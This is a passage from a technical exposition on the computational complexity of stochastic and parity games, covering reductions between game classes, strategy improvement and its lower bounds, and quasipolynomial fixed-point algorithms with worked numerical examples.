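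The old stopping probabilities are too large for this setting. As Berthon and colleagues explain, fixing both strategies no longer leaves a path and a cycle but a whole Markov chain, which may wander for a long time before it settles. Suppose the token must pass 20 fair coin tosses in a row and goes back to the start after every tail. This takes about two million moves on average, and a stopping chance of 1/16 per move would almost always end play first. The new probabilities are

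$$\alpha_k=\left(\frac{1}{16\,(n!)^2M^{2n^2+n}+1}\right)^{k+1},$$

where $M$ is the largest denominator of any probability in the game. For three vertices and fair coins, $\alpha_0$ is about one in 1.2 billion and $\alpha_2$ about $6\times10^{-28}$.

With these numbers, the success probability under any pair of positional strategies barely changes. If two pairs have different probabilities in the parity game, those probabilities differ by more than $1/((n!)^2M^{2n^2})$, so the change is too small to reverse their order. Every optimal strategy in the new game is therefore optimal in the old one, although the converse can fail. To find the original value, one computes optimal strategies in the new game and evaluates them in the old one.

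The new game has size $O(n^5\log M)$ with numbers written in binary, so the reduction is polynomial. But Berthon and colleagues think the reduction is unlikely to solve stochastic parity games efficiently in practice, because $\alpha$ can take so much space to write down.

The route through mean-payoff and discounted games also works with chance, but it too needs more extreme numbers. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, prove that a discount factor is close enough to 1 if

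$$1-\lambda=\frac{1}{(n!)^2\,2^{2n+3}M^{2n^2}},$$

where $M$ now bounds the numerators and denominators of all rewards and probabilities. For $n=3$ and $M=27$, this is about $10^{-30}$, compared with 1/2916 for the robot's game without chance.

### Games of equal difficulty

Simple stochastic games also reduce to stochastic mean-payoff games. The reduction gives each move at the success sink a reward of 1 and every other move a reward of 0. A play that reaches the success sink stays there forever, so its average reward is 1, while any other play has an average of 0.

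In *The Complexity of Solving Stochastic Games on Graphs* (2009), Andersson and Miltersen combined such reductions to show that simple stochastic games are exactly as hard as stochastic parity, mean-payoff and discounted games, and as games whose payoff depends on where play ends. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these, used as a subroutine, would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the others. Chatterjee and Fijalkow also use the reductions to place the threshold questions for all these games in UP ∩ coUP, the class of problems whose yes and no answers each have a unique certificate that can be checked in polynomial time.

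The size of the numbers matters much less in games with chance. For mean-payoff games without chance, Zwick and Paterson give an algorithm that works backwards from the end of a game with $4n^3W$ moves, divides the total by the number of moves, and rounds the result. It takes time proportional to $n^3mW$, so it is fast if the weights are small. For the robot's game, it works back through 2,916 moves, checking five arrows at each. Gurvich and Miltersen show that if stochastic mean-payoff games have an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when all rewards and probabilities are small numbers, they also have a polynomial-time algorithm for all rewards and probabilities. A simple stochastic game needs only fair coins and the rewards 0 and 1, so restricting the numbers makes the problem no easier.

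Finding values and finding optimal strategies can also differ in difficulty. Andersson and Miltersen showed how to compute optimal strategies for a simple stochastic game from its values in linear time. Zwick and Paterson had asked whether finding optimal strategies is harder than finding values in mean-payoff games. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them from scratch* (2026) shows that computing optimal strategies for these games from their values is as hard as solving the games without them.

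The equivalence assumes that the players take turns. If they move simultaneously, as in Shapley's original model, computing exact optimal strategies is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, according to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025). Nobody knows whether that comparison problem is in NP.

### From games to semidefinite programs

*Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) extends the chain of reductions to a problem in continuous optimisation, the feasibility problem of deciding whether a semidefinite program has a solution. A semidefinite program is like a linear program, but it can also require a symmetric matrix $S$, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, to satisfy $y^{\top}Sy\ge0$ for every vector $y$. For a two-by-two matrix with non-negative diagonal entries $X_u$ and $X_w$ and both off-diagonal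 entries equal to $X_v$, this requirement is $X_v^2\le X_uX_w$.

They start with a stopping game, where the value at a vertex is at least 1/2 exactly when some list of numbers $x_v$ satisfies the value equations with "=" weakened to "≤" at the player and chance vertices, and has at least 1/2 at that vertex. A linear program cannot express the agent's condition, because "at most the larger of two unknowns" does not describe a convex set. (Checking a fixed agent strategy avoided this problem, since it left no maximum to take.) Bodirsky and colleagues replace each $x_v$ with $X_v=t^{x_v}$ for an enormous number $t$:

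| Vertex with successors $u$ and $w$ | Condition on $x$ | Condition on $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $x_v\le\max(x_u,x_w)$ | $X_v\le X_u+X_w$ |
| Environment | $x_v\le\min(x_u,x_w)$ | $X_v\le X_u$ and $X_v\le X_w$ |
| Chance | $x_v\le\tfrac12(x_u+x_w)$ | $X_v^2\le X_uX_w$ |

The sum in the agent's row is at most twice its larger term, so $x_v$ exceeds the maximum by at most $\log_t2$, which is negligible for large enough $t$. The proof needs a $t$ with exponentially many digits, too many to write down in polynomial time. The semidefinite program can build it by repeated squaring, since $X_1\ge X_0^2$ is itself a two-by-two matrix condition. Ten squarings turn 2 into $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. Further conditions from duality theory replace these lower bounds with exact values.

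A polynomial-time algorithm for semidefinite feasibility would therefore solve all the games in this section in polynomial time. But semidefinite feasibility may be harder than the games. It is either in both NP and coNP or in neither, and nobody has established which. Bodirsky and colleagues also hope to use the reduction to find difficult test cases. Some parity games have already led to exponential lower bounds for several versions of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming.

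### Which way a fast algorithm travels

Every parity game translates into a simple stochastic game, so a fast solver for simple stochastic games can also solve parity games. The chain of reductions doesn't let a fast solver for parity games without chance solve simple stochastic games, because it gives no way to express their coin tosses as priorities. Zwick and Paterson believed that even mean-payoff games are strictly easier than simple stochastic games.

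Cristian Calude and colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games in 2017, but later work indicated that methods of this kind do not extend even to mean-payoff games, as Bodirsky and colleagues report. Soleymani and Farina found a quasipolynomial algorithm that covers simple stochastic games, which are harder, and the reductions extend their result to parity, mean-payoff and discounted games, with or without chance. The reductions increase the size of the game, but if a game of size $n$ becomes one of size $n^5$, the logarithm of its size grows only by a factor of five, so a quasipolynomial running time remains quasipolynomial.

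## Strategy improvement and the effect of a fixed discount factor

Checking a strategy for the agent also shows where the strategy is weak. Strategy improvement, also called strategy iteration or policy iteration, changes the strategy in those places, checks the new one, and repeats. It takes only a few rounds on most games that people have tried, but exponentially many on some that theorists designed to make it slow. If future rewards are discounted at a fixed rate, the number of rounds is at most polynomial.

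### Fix, respond, switch

Ronald Howard introduced the method for MDPs in 1960, and Hoffman and Karp extended it to a class of two-player games in 1966. For a simple stochastic game it works like this:

1. Choose any positional strategy $\sigma$ for the agent.
2. Compute the environment's best response to $\sigma$ and the resulting probability of success $x_v$ from every vertex $v$.
3. At each agent vertex, look for a successor with a higher $x$ than the current choice. If there is one, switch to the best. If there is none, keep the current choice, even if another is equally good.
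4. If nothing changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new strategy.

In the stopping version of the example game, a lottery ends play in failure with probability 0.01 before each move out of *a* or *e*. If the agent starts with "always move to *e*", the environment's best response is to send play back to *a*, so $x_a=x_e=0$. At *a* the gamble is worth 1/2 and *e* is worth 0, so the agent switches to the gamble. The environment's best response is still to send play back, which now gives $x_a=0.495$ and $x_e\approx0.490$. The gamble is worth 1/2 and *e* is worth only about 0.490, so the agent keeps the gamble and the algorithm stops after two rounds.

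The rule about ties matters because, in the original game, without the lottery, an agent that switched on ties could move from the gamble to *e*, fall to 0, switch back, and repeat this forever.

It also matters whose strategy we improve. If we start in the original game with the environment's strategy "send play on to the 3/4 gamble", the agent responds by moving to *e*. The number at both of the environment's options is then 3/4, so the algorithm stops at a false solution. Improving the agent's strategy avoids this. The final numbers are then probabilities that the agent can guarantee, so they cannot exceed the true values. They also satisfy the value equations, whose least solution is the true values, so they cannot be lower. In the stopping version, improving either player's strategy works. With the same starting strategy for the environment, the number at *a* is about 0.735 instead of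 0.75, so the environment switches.

### Why the process ends

In a stopping game, each round leaves the agent at least as well off from every vertex and strictly better off from some. Suppose the agent plays its new strategy while the old numbers $x$ stay fixed. The expected value of $x$ at the token's position never falls, because the agent's new choices lead to vertices where $x$ is at least as high, chance leaves the average unchanged, and the environment's best response already went to the successors with the lowest $x$. Play is sure to reach a sink, where $x$ is 1 or 0, so the final expectation is the probability of success. This probability is therefore at least $x_v$ from every vertex $v$, and higher if the agent switched at $v$.

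The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier strategy, and it must stop because there are only finitely many strategies. When no improving switch is left, the computed numbers satisfy the value equations. These equations have only one solution in a stopping game, so the numbers are the game's values. The steady improvement also helps in verification, because a user who runs out of time still has a strategy with a known guarantee.

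Letting both players switch at once avoids the best-response computation, but *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* (Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not always converge. The problem appears even in the example game. Suppose the agent takes the 1/2 gamble and the environment sends play on from *e*. The agent switches to *e* because the value there is 0.7425, while the environment switches to sending play back because the value at *a* is 0.495. The agent's chance of success falls from 0.495 to 0 in a single round.

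The proof of progress also relies on the fact that raising the number at one vertex never lowers the number at another. Chatterjee and colleagues study more general equations with minima and maxima, in which some coefficients may be negative. They give a class of such equations for which strategy improvement diverges but repeatedly applying the equations to a list of numbers converges.

### A counter that forces exponentially many rounds

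The termination proof bounds the number of rounds only by the number of strategies. In 2009, Oliver Friedmann showed that the algorithm can need exponentially many rounds, using parity games in which the agent's successive strategies behave like a binary counter.

Each bit of the counter is a small loop, which the agent can close by choosing to stay in it, and a closed loop represents a 1. Closing a loop forces the environment to leave it by an exit that is good for the agent, and each bit's exit is worth more than those of all lower bits together. Once a higher loop closes, the agent does better in every lower loop by heading straight for the new exit, so its next switches open the lower loops and reset their bits to 0. Extra vertices delay the closing of higher loops by giving the agent a series of slightly better alternatives, so the lowest open loop closes first. The counter therefore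 runs through all its values. With 50 bits this takes more than $10^{15}$ rounds, although the size of the game grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

In 2010, John Fearnley adapted the construction to MDPs by replacing the environment's choices with random moves. Strategy improvement can therefore be slow even without an opponent, and even on a problem that linear programming solves in polynomial time.

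From any strategy in a stopping game, the agent can reach a given optimal strategy by making improving switches one at a time, with at most one switch per agent vertex. While the current strategy is not optimal, there is always some vertex where switching to the optimal strategy's choice is an improvement, since otherwise the optimal strategy could do no better than the current one. Making only these switches changes each vertex at most once. However, the agent cannot recognise them, because other switches look just as good and later have to be undone.

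Researchers have therefore tried many rules for choosing among the improving switches. In an MDP, a single switch corresponds to a step of the simplex method, which solves a linear program by moving between corners of the region that the constraints allow. A pivot rule chooses the next corner. Friedmann used games to show that Zadeh's rule, which favours the switch made least often so far, can take more than polynomially many steps. Disser, Loho and colleagues use MDPs and parity games to prove further lower bounds for pivot rules. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, by Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra, also mentions bad instances for random rules and for a symmetric version of strategy improvement that improves both players' strategies.

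### Random choices and few coin tosses

Randomness makes strategy improvement faster, though not polynomial. In 1995, Walter Ludwig found a randomised version whose expected running time is subexponential, about $2^{\sqrt n}$ instead of $2^n$ when the agent has $n$ vertices with two choices each. The algorithm picks one of these vertices at random, fixes the agent's current choice there, and solves the rest of the game by the same method. It then checks whether switching the fixed choice would help. If so, it switches and solves the game again from the improved strategy.

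The second search is usually much smaller than the first. For each agent vertex, consider the best strategy that keeps the current choice there, and rank the vertices by how good these strategies are, from worst to best. Suppose the frozen vertex has rank $i$. Once the agent has switched there, its strategy is already better than any strategy that keeps the old choice at any of the $i$ lowest-ranked vertices. The agent will never go back to those choices, so at most $n-i$ vertices remain undecided. The algorithm doesn't know the ranking, but because it picked the vertex at random, every rank was equally likely. The expected number of strategies it evaluates is therefore at most $T(n)$, where

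$$T(n)=T(n-1)+\frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}T(j),\qquad T(0)=1.$$

For 100 agent vertices this gives about 28 million, compared with $10^{30}$ possible strategies. A more recent variant handles vertices with many choices. It deletes a random action that the current strategy doesn't use, solves the remaining game, and tests whether the deleted action would improve the result. With $n$ states and $m\ge2n$ actions, it takes $e^{O(\sqrt{n\ln(m/n)})}$ time.

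Other algorithms are fast when the game has few chance vertices, even if the players own many vertices. Gimbert and Horn's method starts with a guessed ranking of the chance vertices by value. A backward search then finds the players' moves by marking every vertex from which the agent can force play to the best chance vertex, then those from which it can force play to the second best or better, and so on. Fixing these moves gives a Markov chain, which the algorithm solves to check whether the values agree with the guessed ranking. A further test excludes loops that could support a false solution.

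In the example game, each gamble is one chance vertex. Suppose the 3/4 gamble is guessed to rank above the 1/2 gamble. The agent cannot force play to the 3/4 gamble from either *a* or *e*, since the environment can always return the token. The agent can force the 1/2 gamble or better from both, so both get the value 1/2, which is correct. The opposite ranking fails immediately because it contradicts the gambles' own values.

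With $r$ chance vertices there are $r!$ rankings, or about 3.6 million for $r=10$ and $2.4\times10^{18}$ for $r=20$. David Auger, Pierre Coucheney and Yann Strozecki later reduced the expected time to $2^{O(r)}$ times a polynomial in the size of the game by combining the rankings with a simplified form of Ludwig's random search. Their method also allows arbitrary probabilities at chance vertices, whereas the bound of Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, also exponential in $r$, is for fair coins.

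### Why a fixed discount factor makes the method fast

Yinyu Ye proved that Howard's algorithm solves discounted MDPs in strongly polynomial time when the discount factor $\lambda$ is fixed. This means the number of arithmetic operations is at most polynomial in the number of states $n$ and the number of actions $m$, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

Ye used the linear program of an MDP to prove that after a certain number of rounds, the algorithm must have permanently discarded some action. Two-player games have no comparable linear program, so it was surprising that the argument also worked for them. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) replaced the quantities from the linear program with quantities defined directly in the game. It also removed a factor of $n$ from Ye's bound.

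Their proof first bounds how fast the values improve. One round of strategy improvement does at least as well as one round of value iteration, which applies the value equations once to the current values. In a discounted game, each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\lambda$. So if the agent's strategy falls short of the optimal value by at most $D$ at every state, after $t$ more rounds the shortfall is at most $\lambda^tD$.

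The proof then asks which action is to blame for the shortfall. Let $x^*$ be the optimal values of the discounted sum. The loss from taking action $a$ once at state $v$, and playing optimally afterwards, is

$$g_a=x^*_v-\Bigl(r_a+\lambda\sum_w p(w\mid a)\,x^*_w\Bigr),$$

where $r_a$ is the action's reward. For the agent's actions $g_a$ is never negative. For the environment's it is never positive, because a mistake by the environment can only help the agent.

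Let $S_k$ be the total shortfall over all states in round $k$, and let $a$ be the action with the greatest loss $g_a$ in that round's strategy. If we start once from every state, the discounted number of moves adds up to $n/(1-\lambda)$, and no move loses more than $g_a$. Therefore

$$S_k\le\frac{n}{1-\lambda}\,g_a.$$

Now suppose the agent still uses $a$ in a later round $\ell$. The shortfall at the state where it uses $a$ is at least $g_a$, so $S_\ell\ge g_a$. But $S_\ell$ is at most $n\lambda^{\ell-k}S_k$, because the shortfall at each state has shrunk. These inequalities are compatible only if

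$$\ell-k\le L=\log_{1/\lambda}\frac{n^2}{1-\lambda}.$$

After $L$ rounds, the algorithm has discarded $a$ for good, and there are only $m$ actions to discard. The total number of rounds is therefore at most

$$(m+1)\left(1+\log_{1/\lambda}\frac{n^2}{1-\lambda}\right)=O\!\left(\frac{m}{1-\lambda}\log\frac{n}{1-\lambda}\right).$$

Rewards and probabilities don't appear in the bound at all. The discount factor does, and its effect is large. For a game with 100 states and two actions at each, the bound gives:

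| Discount factor | Average length of play if discounting is a chance of stopping | Rounds until an action must disappear | Bound on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 moves | 109 | 22,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 moves | 184,000 | 37 million |

These numbers are far above what the algorithm usually needs. The stopping version of the example game is a discounted game with $\lambda=0.99$. It has three states and five actions, counting a state for finished play. The bound therefore allows about 4,000 rounds, but the run above took two.

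Chatterjee and colleagues improved the bound by a logarithmic factor in 2026. They used the spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues of a Markov chain's transition matrix, which controls how fast the chain approaches its long-run distribution. The improvement is modest compared with the effect of $1/(1-\lambda)$. In the second row of the table, removing the logarithm would still leave about two million rounds.

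Strategy improvement also works in robust MDPs, where the transition probabilities can take any values in a permitted set. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives strongly polynomial algorithms for these models.

### Undiscounted games need a discount factor extremely close to 1

We can turn an undiscounted game into a discounted one, but the discount factor then depends on the game. For a parity game with 100 vertices and ten priorities, the translation through mean-payoff games needs a discount factor $\lambda$ with $1-\lambda=2.5\times10^{-27}$. If each vertex has two outgoing arrows, the bound of Hansen and colleagues is about $6\times10^{30}$ rounds. The agent has at most $2^{100}$ strategies, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, so this bound is worse than the trivial bound from trying every strategy.

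The bound is worse for games with coin tosses. The standard way of turning a simple stochastic game with $n$ vertices into a stopping game uses a stopping probability of $2^{-9n}$, so $1/(1-\lambda)$ is $2^{9n}$. The bound grows with this number, so it is exponential in $n$. An algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the number's length, about $9n$ binary digits, would run in polynomial time.

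Friedmann's counter shows that a better analysis of the standard algorithm cannot solve the problem. As Hansen and colleagues explain, the algorithm takes exponential time on some undiscounted games, and on some discounted games if the discount factor is part of the input. A modeller who has a real reason to use $\lambda=0.99$, such as a system that fails at random once in every hundred moves on average, can rely on the polynomial bound. Adding a discount only to make the computation easier changes the question, because an agent may then prefer an early, uncertain success to a later, more certain one.

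### Deterministic games at any discount factor

If every move has only one possible outcome, an algorithm can sometimes have a polynomial bound that holds at any discount factor, depending on how many switches it makes at once. Ian Post and Ye proved that the simplex method is strongly polynomial on deterministic MDPs when it always makes the single switch with the largest immediate gain (Dantzig's rule). *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) cites a recent construction of deterministic MDPs on which Howard's algorithm, which switches everywhere it can, takes exponentially many rounds.

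*Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) proves that the cautious rule can also fail in deterministic two-player games. In *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial*, Mei, Sun and Ye (2026) obtained a polynomial bound for what they call forward games, which have no cycles that both players help to form. The failure must therefore involve such cycles. In a forward game, each player may have loops of its own, but once play passes from one player's loops to the other's, it never returns to the first player's loops. Chess and Go are forward games if the model includes a rule against repeating positions.

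On a forward game, strategy improvement needs at most $O(n^6m^4\log^4n)$ simplex steps, even if the algorithm doesn't know the game's structure. If we know the structure, we can solve the game backwards from the end, one group of connected states at a time. A single player controls each group, so each group is an MDP, and the bound drops to $O(n^3m^2\log^2n)$. The example game is not a forward game, because *a* and *e* form a cycle that the definition excludes.

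### What happens when the rewards are slightly noisy

The counter games need finely tuned rewards, which real problems rarely have. Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise by measuring how long an algorithm takes when an adversary chooses the input and its numbers are then changed slightly at random. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this method in 2004 to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

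In October 2026, two groups independently did the same for deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games. The adversary picks the graph and a reward between −1 and 1 for every arrow, and each reward then receives independent noise, for instance from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\rho$. Loff and Skomra proved that a version of strategy improvement runs in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\rho$ with high probability. In 2024 they had proved this only for ergodic graphs, where the two players cannot trap each other in separate parts. They also gave value-iteration algorithms with similar guarantees.

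Asadi and colleagues proved the stronger result that the expected running time is polynomial. Suppose an algorithm takes $2^n$ steps on a fraction $2^{-n/2}$ of the disturbed inputs and is fast on the rest. It is fast with overwhelming probability, but its expected running time is at least $2^{n/2}$. Restarting the algorithm doesn't help, because the noise is part of the input and stays the same.

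Both proofs depend on the fast algorithms for a fixed discount factor. A mean-payoff game requires a discount factor extremely close to 1 only if some choices are almost equally good, because a smaller factor could then reverse their order. Noise makes such near-ties unlikely. With noise added, $1-\lambda$ can typically be as large as one over a polynomial, which makes the bound of Hansen and colleagues polynomial. Asadi and colleagues don't need to know the right $\lambda$ in advance, because they run strategy improvement with discount factors $1-e^{-k}$ for increasing $k$ (about 0.63, 0.86, 0.95 and so on), restarting each time.

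These results don't explain why strategy improvement works well on simple stochastic games. Asadi and colleagues point to an earlier proof that policy iteration can take more than polynomial time on MDPs even after smoothing, which rules out extending their theorem to games with chance. The theorem is also of little use for parity games, even though they contain no chance. With 100 vertices and ten priorities, the weights in the translation range in size from 100 to $10^{20}$. After scaling to the interval from −1 to 1, noise of one part in a million would be larger than the weights of most priorities, so the algorithm would solve a different game from the original.

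### Linear programming solves MDPs but not games

In November 2026, Huiberts reported OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. An MDP's linear program has one unknown for each state and one inequality for each action, so the algorithm solves it in a number of operations bounded by a polynomial in $n$ and $m$, whatever the discount factor and even without discounting. Checking a fixed strategy in a simple stochastic game benefits in the same way, as does each round of strategy improvement, but the number of rounds does not change.

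OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to which a short path always connects any two corners of a linear program's feasible region. Therefore, no pivot rule can make a simplex method that only walks from corner to corner run in polynomial time on every linear program. This obstacle does not arise in a discounted MDP, because each corner is a strategy, and any strategy can be turned into any other by switching the action in each state at most once.

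A two-player game resists linear programming because its players pull the numbers in opposite directions. At an agent vertex, the value is the smallest number that is at least as large as every option. At an environment vertex, it is the largest number that is at most as large as every option. In the stopping version of the example, the inequalities are

$$x_a\ge0.495,\qquad x_a\ge0.99\,x_e,\qquad x_e\le0.99\,x_a,\qquad x_e\le0.7425.$$

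A linear program minimises a single quantity, but we want $x_a$ small and $x_e$ large. Minimising $x_a-x_e$ happens to give the correct values, 0.495 and about 0.490. But if we minimise $x_a-2x_e$, we get $x_a=0.75$ and $x_e=0.7425$, because raising $x_a$ by 1 allows $2x_e$ to rise by 1.98. Equal weights don't work in general, because adding a second copy of *e* to the game has the same effect as doubling its weight. Suitable weights depend on how often optimal play visits each vertex, and finding that out is part of solving the game.

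Mei and colleagues write the game in a form that resembles a linear program, except that one player minimises and the other maximises the same linear expression. Each unknown is the discounted number of times that a player uses a particular action. Both players' unknowns appear in the same equations, because the number of visits to the agent's states depends on what the environment does. The players therefore cannot choose their numbers independently, unlike in a matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors, which linear programming can solve.

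A game can have a polynomial-time algorithm without being a linear program. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 28 November 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. These include simple stochastic games, so the algorithm places the threshold question in P, settling a problem open since Condon's 1992 paper. Through known reductions, parity and mean-payoff games are also solvable in polynomial time. Weeks earlier, the best general bounds were quasipolynomial, including those in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue dated 7 October. Almost everything written about the complexity of these games predates the algorithm and describes polynomial-time solvability as an open question.

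## Approximating a fixed point in quasipolynomial time

The polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai listed in November 2026 came weeks after several quasipolynomial ones. One of these, by Soleymani and Farina, finds the fixed point of any map that brings all points closer together, whether or not the map comes from a game.

### The value update as a contraction

Let $x$ be a vector with one number for each of a game's $d$ non-sink vertices, and let $F(x)$ be the vector we get by applying the value equations to $x$ once. The true values form a fixed point of $F$, a vector $x$ with $F(x)=x$. The distance $\|x-y\|_\infty$ between two vectors is the largest absolute difference in any coordinate.

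Taking maxima, minima and averages never increases this distance, so mathematicians call $F$ a nonexpansion. If play also stops in failure with probability $\gamma$ before each move, the update becomes $f=(1-\gamma)F$, and

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\infty\le(1-\gamma)\,\|x-y\|_\infty .$$

This makes $f$ a contraction. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point $x^*$ and that repeatedly applying the map to any starting point produces a sequence that converges to $x^*$.

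Repeated updates can take a very long time to approach the correct values. The standard stopping probability for a game with five vertices is $2^{-45}$. In the example game, suppose we start with 0.6 at both *a* and *e*. Each update multiplies both numbers by $1-2^{-45}$, so they need more than six trillion updates to fall to the correct value of 1/2.

The same example shows why a small change is poor evidence of a small error. The first update moves the numbers by less than $2^{-45}$, although they are off by 0.1. In general, if $x$ lies at distance $\delta$ from the fixed point and one update moves it by a distance $m$, then

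$$\gamma\delta\le m\le(2-\gamma)\delta .$$

Both inequalities follow from writing $x-f(x)$ as $(x-x^*)+(f(x^*)-f(x))$, since the second term is at most $1-\gamma$ times as large as the first. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the fixed point, it is therefore enough to find a point that $f$ moves by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$.

### From an approximation to the exact value

The possible values of a fair-coin game with $r$ chance vertices are at least $g=1/16^r$ apart, and the standard stopping probability of $2^{-9n}$ lowers the value by at most $g/2$. If an algorithm finds the modified value with an error below $g/4$, adding $g/4$ to its answer gives a number less than $g/2$ from the original value, so no other possible value is as close.

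In the example game, $g/4$ is about 0.00006, so an answer of 0.49995 at *a* becomes about 0.50001, and 1/2 is the only possible value that close.

For larger games, both $\gamma$ and the permitted error $\varepsilon=g/4$ become extremely small, but together they take at most $13n+2$ binary digits to write down. The running time of an algorithm can therefore grow with a power of $\log(1/\gamma\varepsilon)$, but not with $1/\gamma$.

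### Shrinking a cube around the fixed point

With a single unknown, $f(x)-x$ is positive below the fixed point and negative above it, so each evaluation at a midpoint halves the interval containing the fixed point. With several unknowns, a coordinate can increase under the update even when it is already too high. In the example game with $\gamma=0.01$ and the guess $x_a=0.7$, $x_e=0.6$, the update raises $x_e$ to 0.693, although the correct value is about 0.490, because it computes $x_e$ from $x_a$, which is even further above its own correct value.

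Soleymani and Farina start with the cube $[0,1]^d$, which contains the fixed point. In each round, for every coordinate, they move one of the two opposite faces inwards by $D/8$, where $D$ is the cube's current side length. At least one of the two faces is always $D/2$ or more from the fixed point, so it can be moved safely. Moving the other face excludes the fixed point only if the point lies within $D/8$ of that face. Each round shrinks the side to 7/8 of its length, so each extra binary digit of accuracy takes about five rounds.

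To choose the faces, the algorithm estimates how far each of the $2d$ faces is from the fixed point $x^*$. Let $q$ be the centre of a cube and $E$ its distance from $x^*$. In the coordinate where $q$ is furthest off, one face is $D/2+E$ from $x^*$ and the opposite face is $D/2-E$ from it. These are the largest and smallest of all the distances. Since $f(q)$ is within $(1-\gamma)E$ of $x^*$, the first face is still more than $D/2$ from $f(q)$ and the second still less. One evaluation of $f$ therefore classifies the most extreme faces correctly, but it may misclassify a face whose distance differs from both extremes by more than about $\gamma E$.

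In the example with $\gamma=0.01$, the first evaluation at (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.495 for both unknowns, so both upper faces move down to 0.875. The next centre is 0.4375 in each coordinate, and $f$ returns 0.495 for *a* and 0.433 for *e*. The result for *e* is below the centre, although its true value, 0.490, is above it. This error is harmless here because 0.490 is far from both faces. In a larger game, a coordinate could be close to a face and still get the wrong label if another coordinate were closer to one of its own faces.

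The algorithm improves the labels by shifting faces and querying again. Moving a face outwards adds a known amount to its distance, so the algorithm can change which faces are extreme. The box then has unequal sides, and its centre no longer works. Instead, the algorithm splits the coordinates at the median side length. It solves one problem for the narrow coordinates and one for the wide ones, each with at most $d/2$ unknowns and with all other coordinates held at the centre. After limiting how far each coordinate may lie from its faces, the algorithm combines the two solutions into a point that replaces the centre.

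Shifting the faces by only the guaranteed margin each time would take exponentially many queries, since the number is proportional to one over the margin. Soleymani and Farina avoid this with boosting, a machine learning technique that combines weak classifiers by majority vote and gives more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. If every classifier is right on at least three quarters of the weight, each round multiplies the total weight by at most $\sqrt3/2$. After a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$, the majority vote is right on all $n$ examples.

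Ordinary boosting adjusts the weights by comparing votes with the correct labels, which are unknown here. The algorithm instead uses upper bounds on the total weight of the faces near each extreme. It makes 64 small shifts in each direction, using recursive calls that assume a smaller bound. If those calls are reliable, the faces that need labels move so far that the shift reveals their labels. If they are not, more than three quarters of the permitted weight must lie in a narrow band at the extreme. One further call at half the tolerance then labels that whole band correctly, and the call's errors carry at most a quarter of the permitted weight, as boosting requires.

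A full set of labels takes $\log(1/\gamma\varepsilon)^{O(\log d)}$ queries, and each query leads to problems of half the size. After about $\log d$ halvings, a single unknown is left. The total number of arithmetic operations and evaluations of $f$ is therefore at most

$$\left(\log\frac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2 d}$$

for some constant $C$. For a fixed number of unknowns, this is polynomial in the number of digits of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. Strategy improvement has a bound that grows with $1/\gamma$ itself. In a simple stochastic game the logarithm is proportional to the number of vertices, which gives $2^{O(\log^3 d)}$.

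### A thousand vertices and a million

The table compares this bound with others for a game with $n$ vertices. Logarithms are to base 2, and hidden constants are set to 1 except in the row that includes them. The entries in that row are rough because they come from multiplying out the bounds in Soleymani and Farina's proof for a stopping probability of $2^{-9n}$.

| Number of steps | 1,000 vertices | 1,000,000 vertices |
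|---|---|---|
| $n^3$ | $10^{9}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| $n^{\log n}$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^{120}$ |
| $2^{(\log n)^3}$ | $10^{298}$ | $10^{2{,}383}$ |
| The same algorithm, with the constants from the proof | $10^{1{,}900}$ | $10^{10{,}000}$ |
| $2^{\sqrt n(\log n)^2}$ (subexponential) | $10^{945}$ | $10^{119{,}600}$ |
| $2^n$ (every strategy, two choices per vertex) | $10^{301}$ | $10^{301{,}030}$ |

For a thousand vertices, the bound on this algorithm's running time is far worse than the bound for trying every strategy. For a million it is far better, but no computer could carry out $10^{10{,}000}$ steps. A run might finish much sooner than the bound, but a single voting round already makes 129 recursive calls. Strategy improvement is the more practical choice for an actual robot.

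### Other routes to the same bound

The subexponential row refers to the 2026 algorithm of Andrei Feodorov and Sebastian Haslebacher, the first deterministic one to solve simple stochastic games and mean-payoff games in subexponential time. Ludwig's earlier method uses random choices. In 2024, Xi Chen, Yuhao Li and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that about $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ evaluations of $f$ are enough, and they later reduced this to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. But working out where to evaluate $f$ next took exponential time. In *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), they found that each new evaluation point is itself a fixed point of another nonexpansion, so known fixed-point algorithms can replace the exhaustive search. The resulting method is simpler and reduces the time to $(d\log(1/\varepsilon))^{O(d)}$, which is still exponential.

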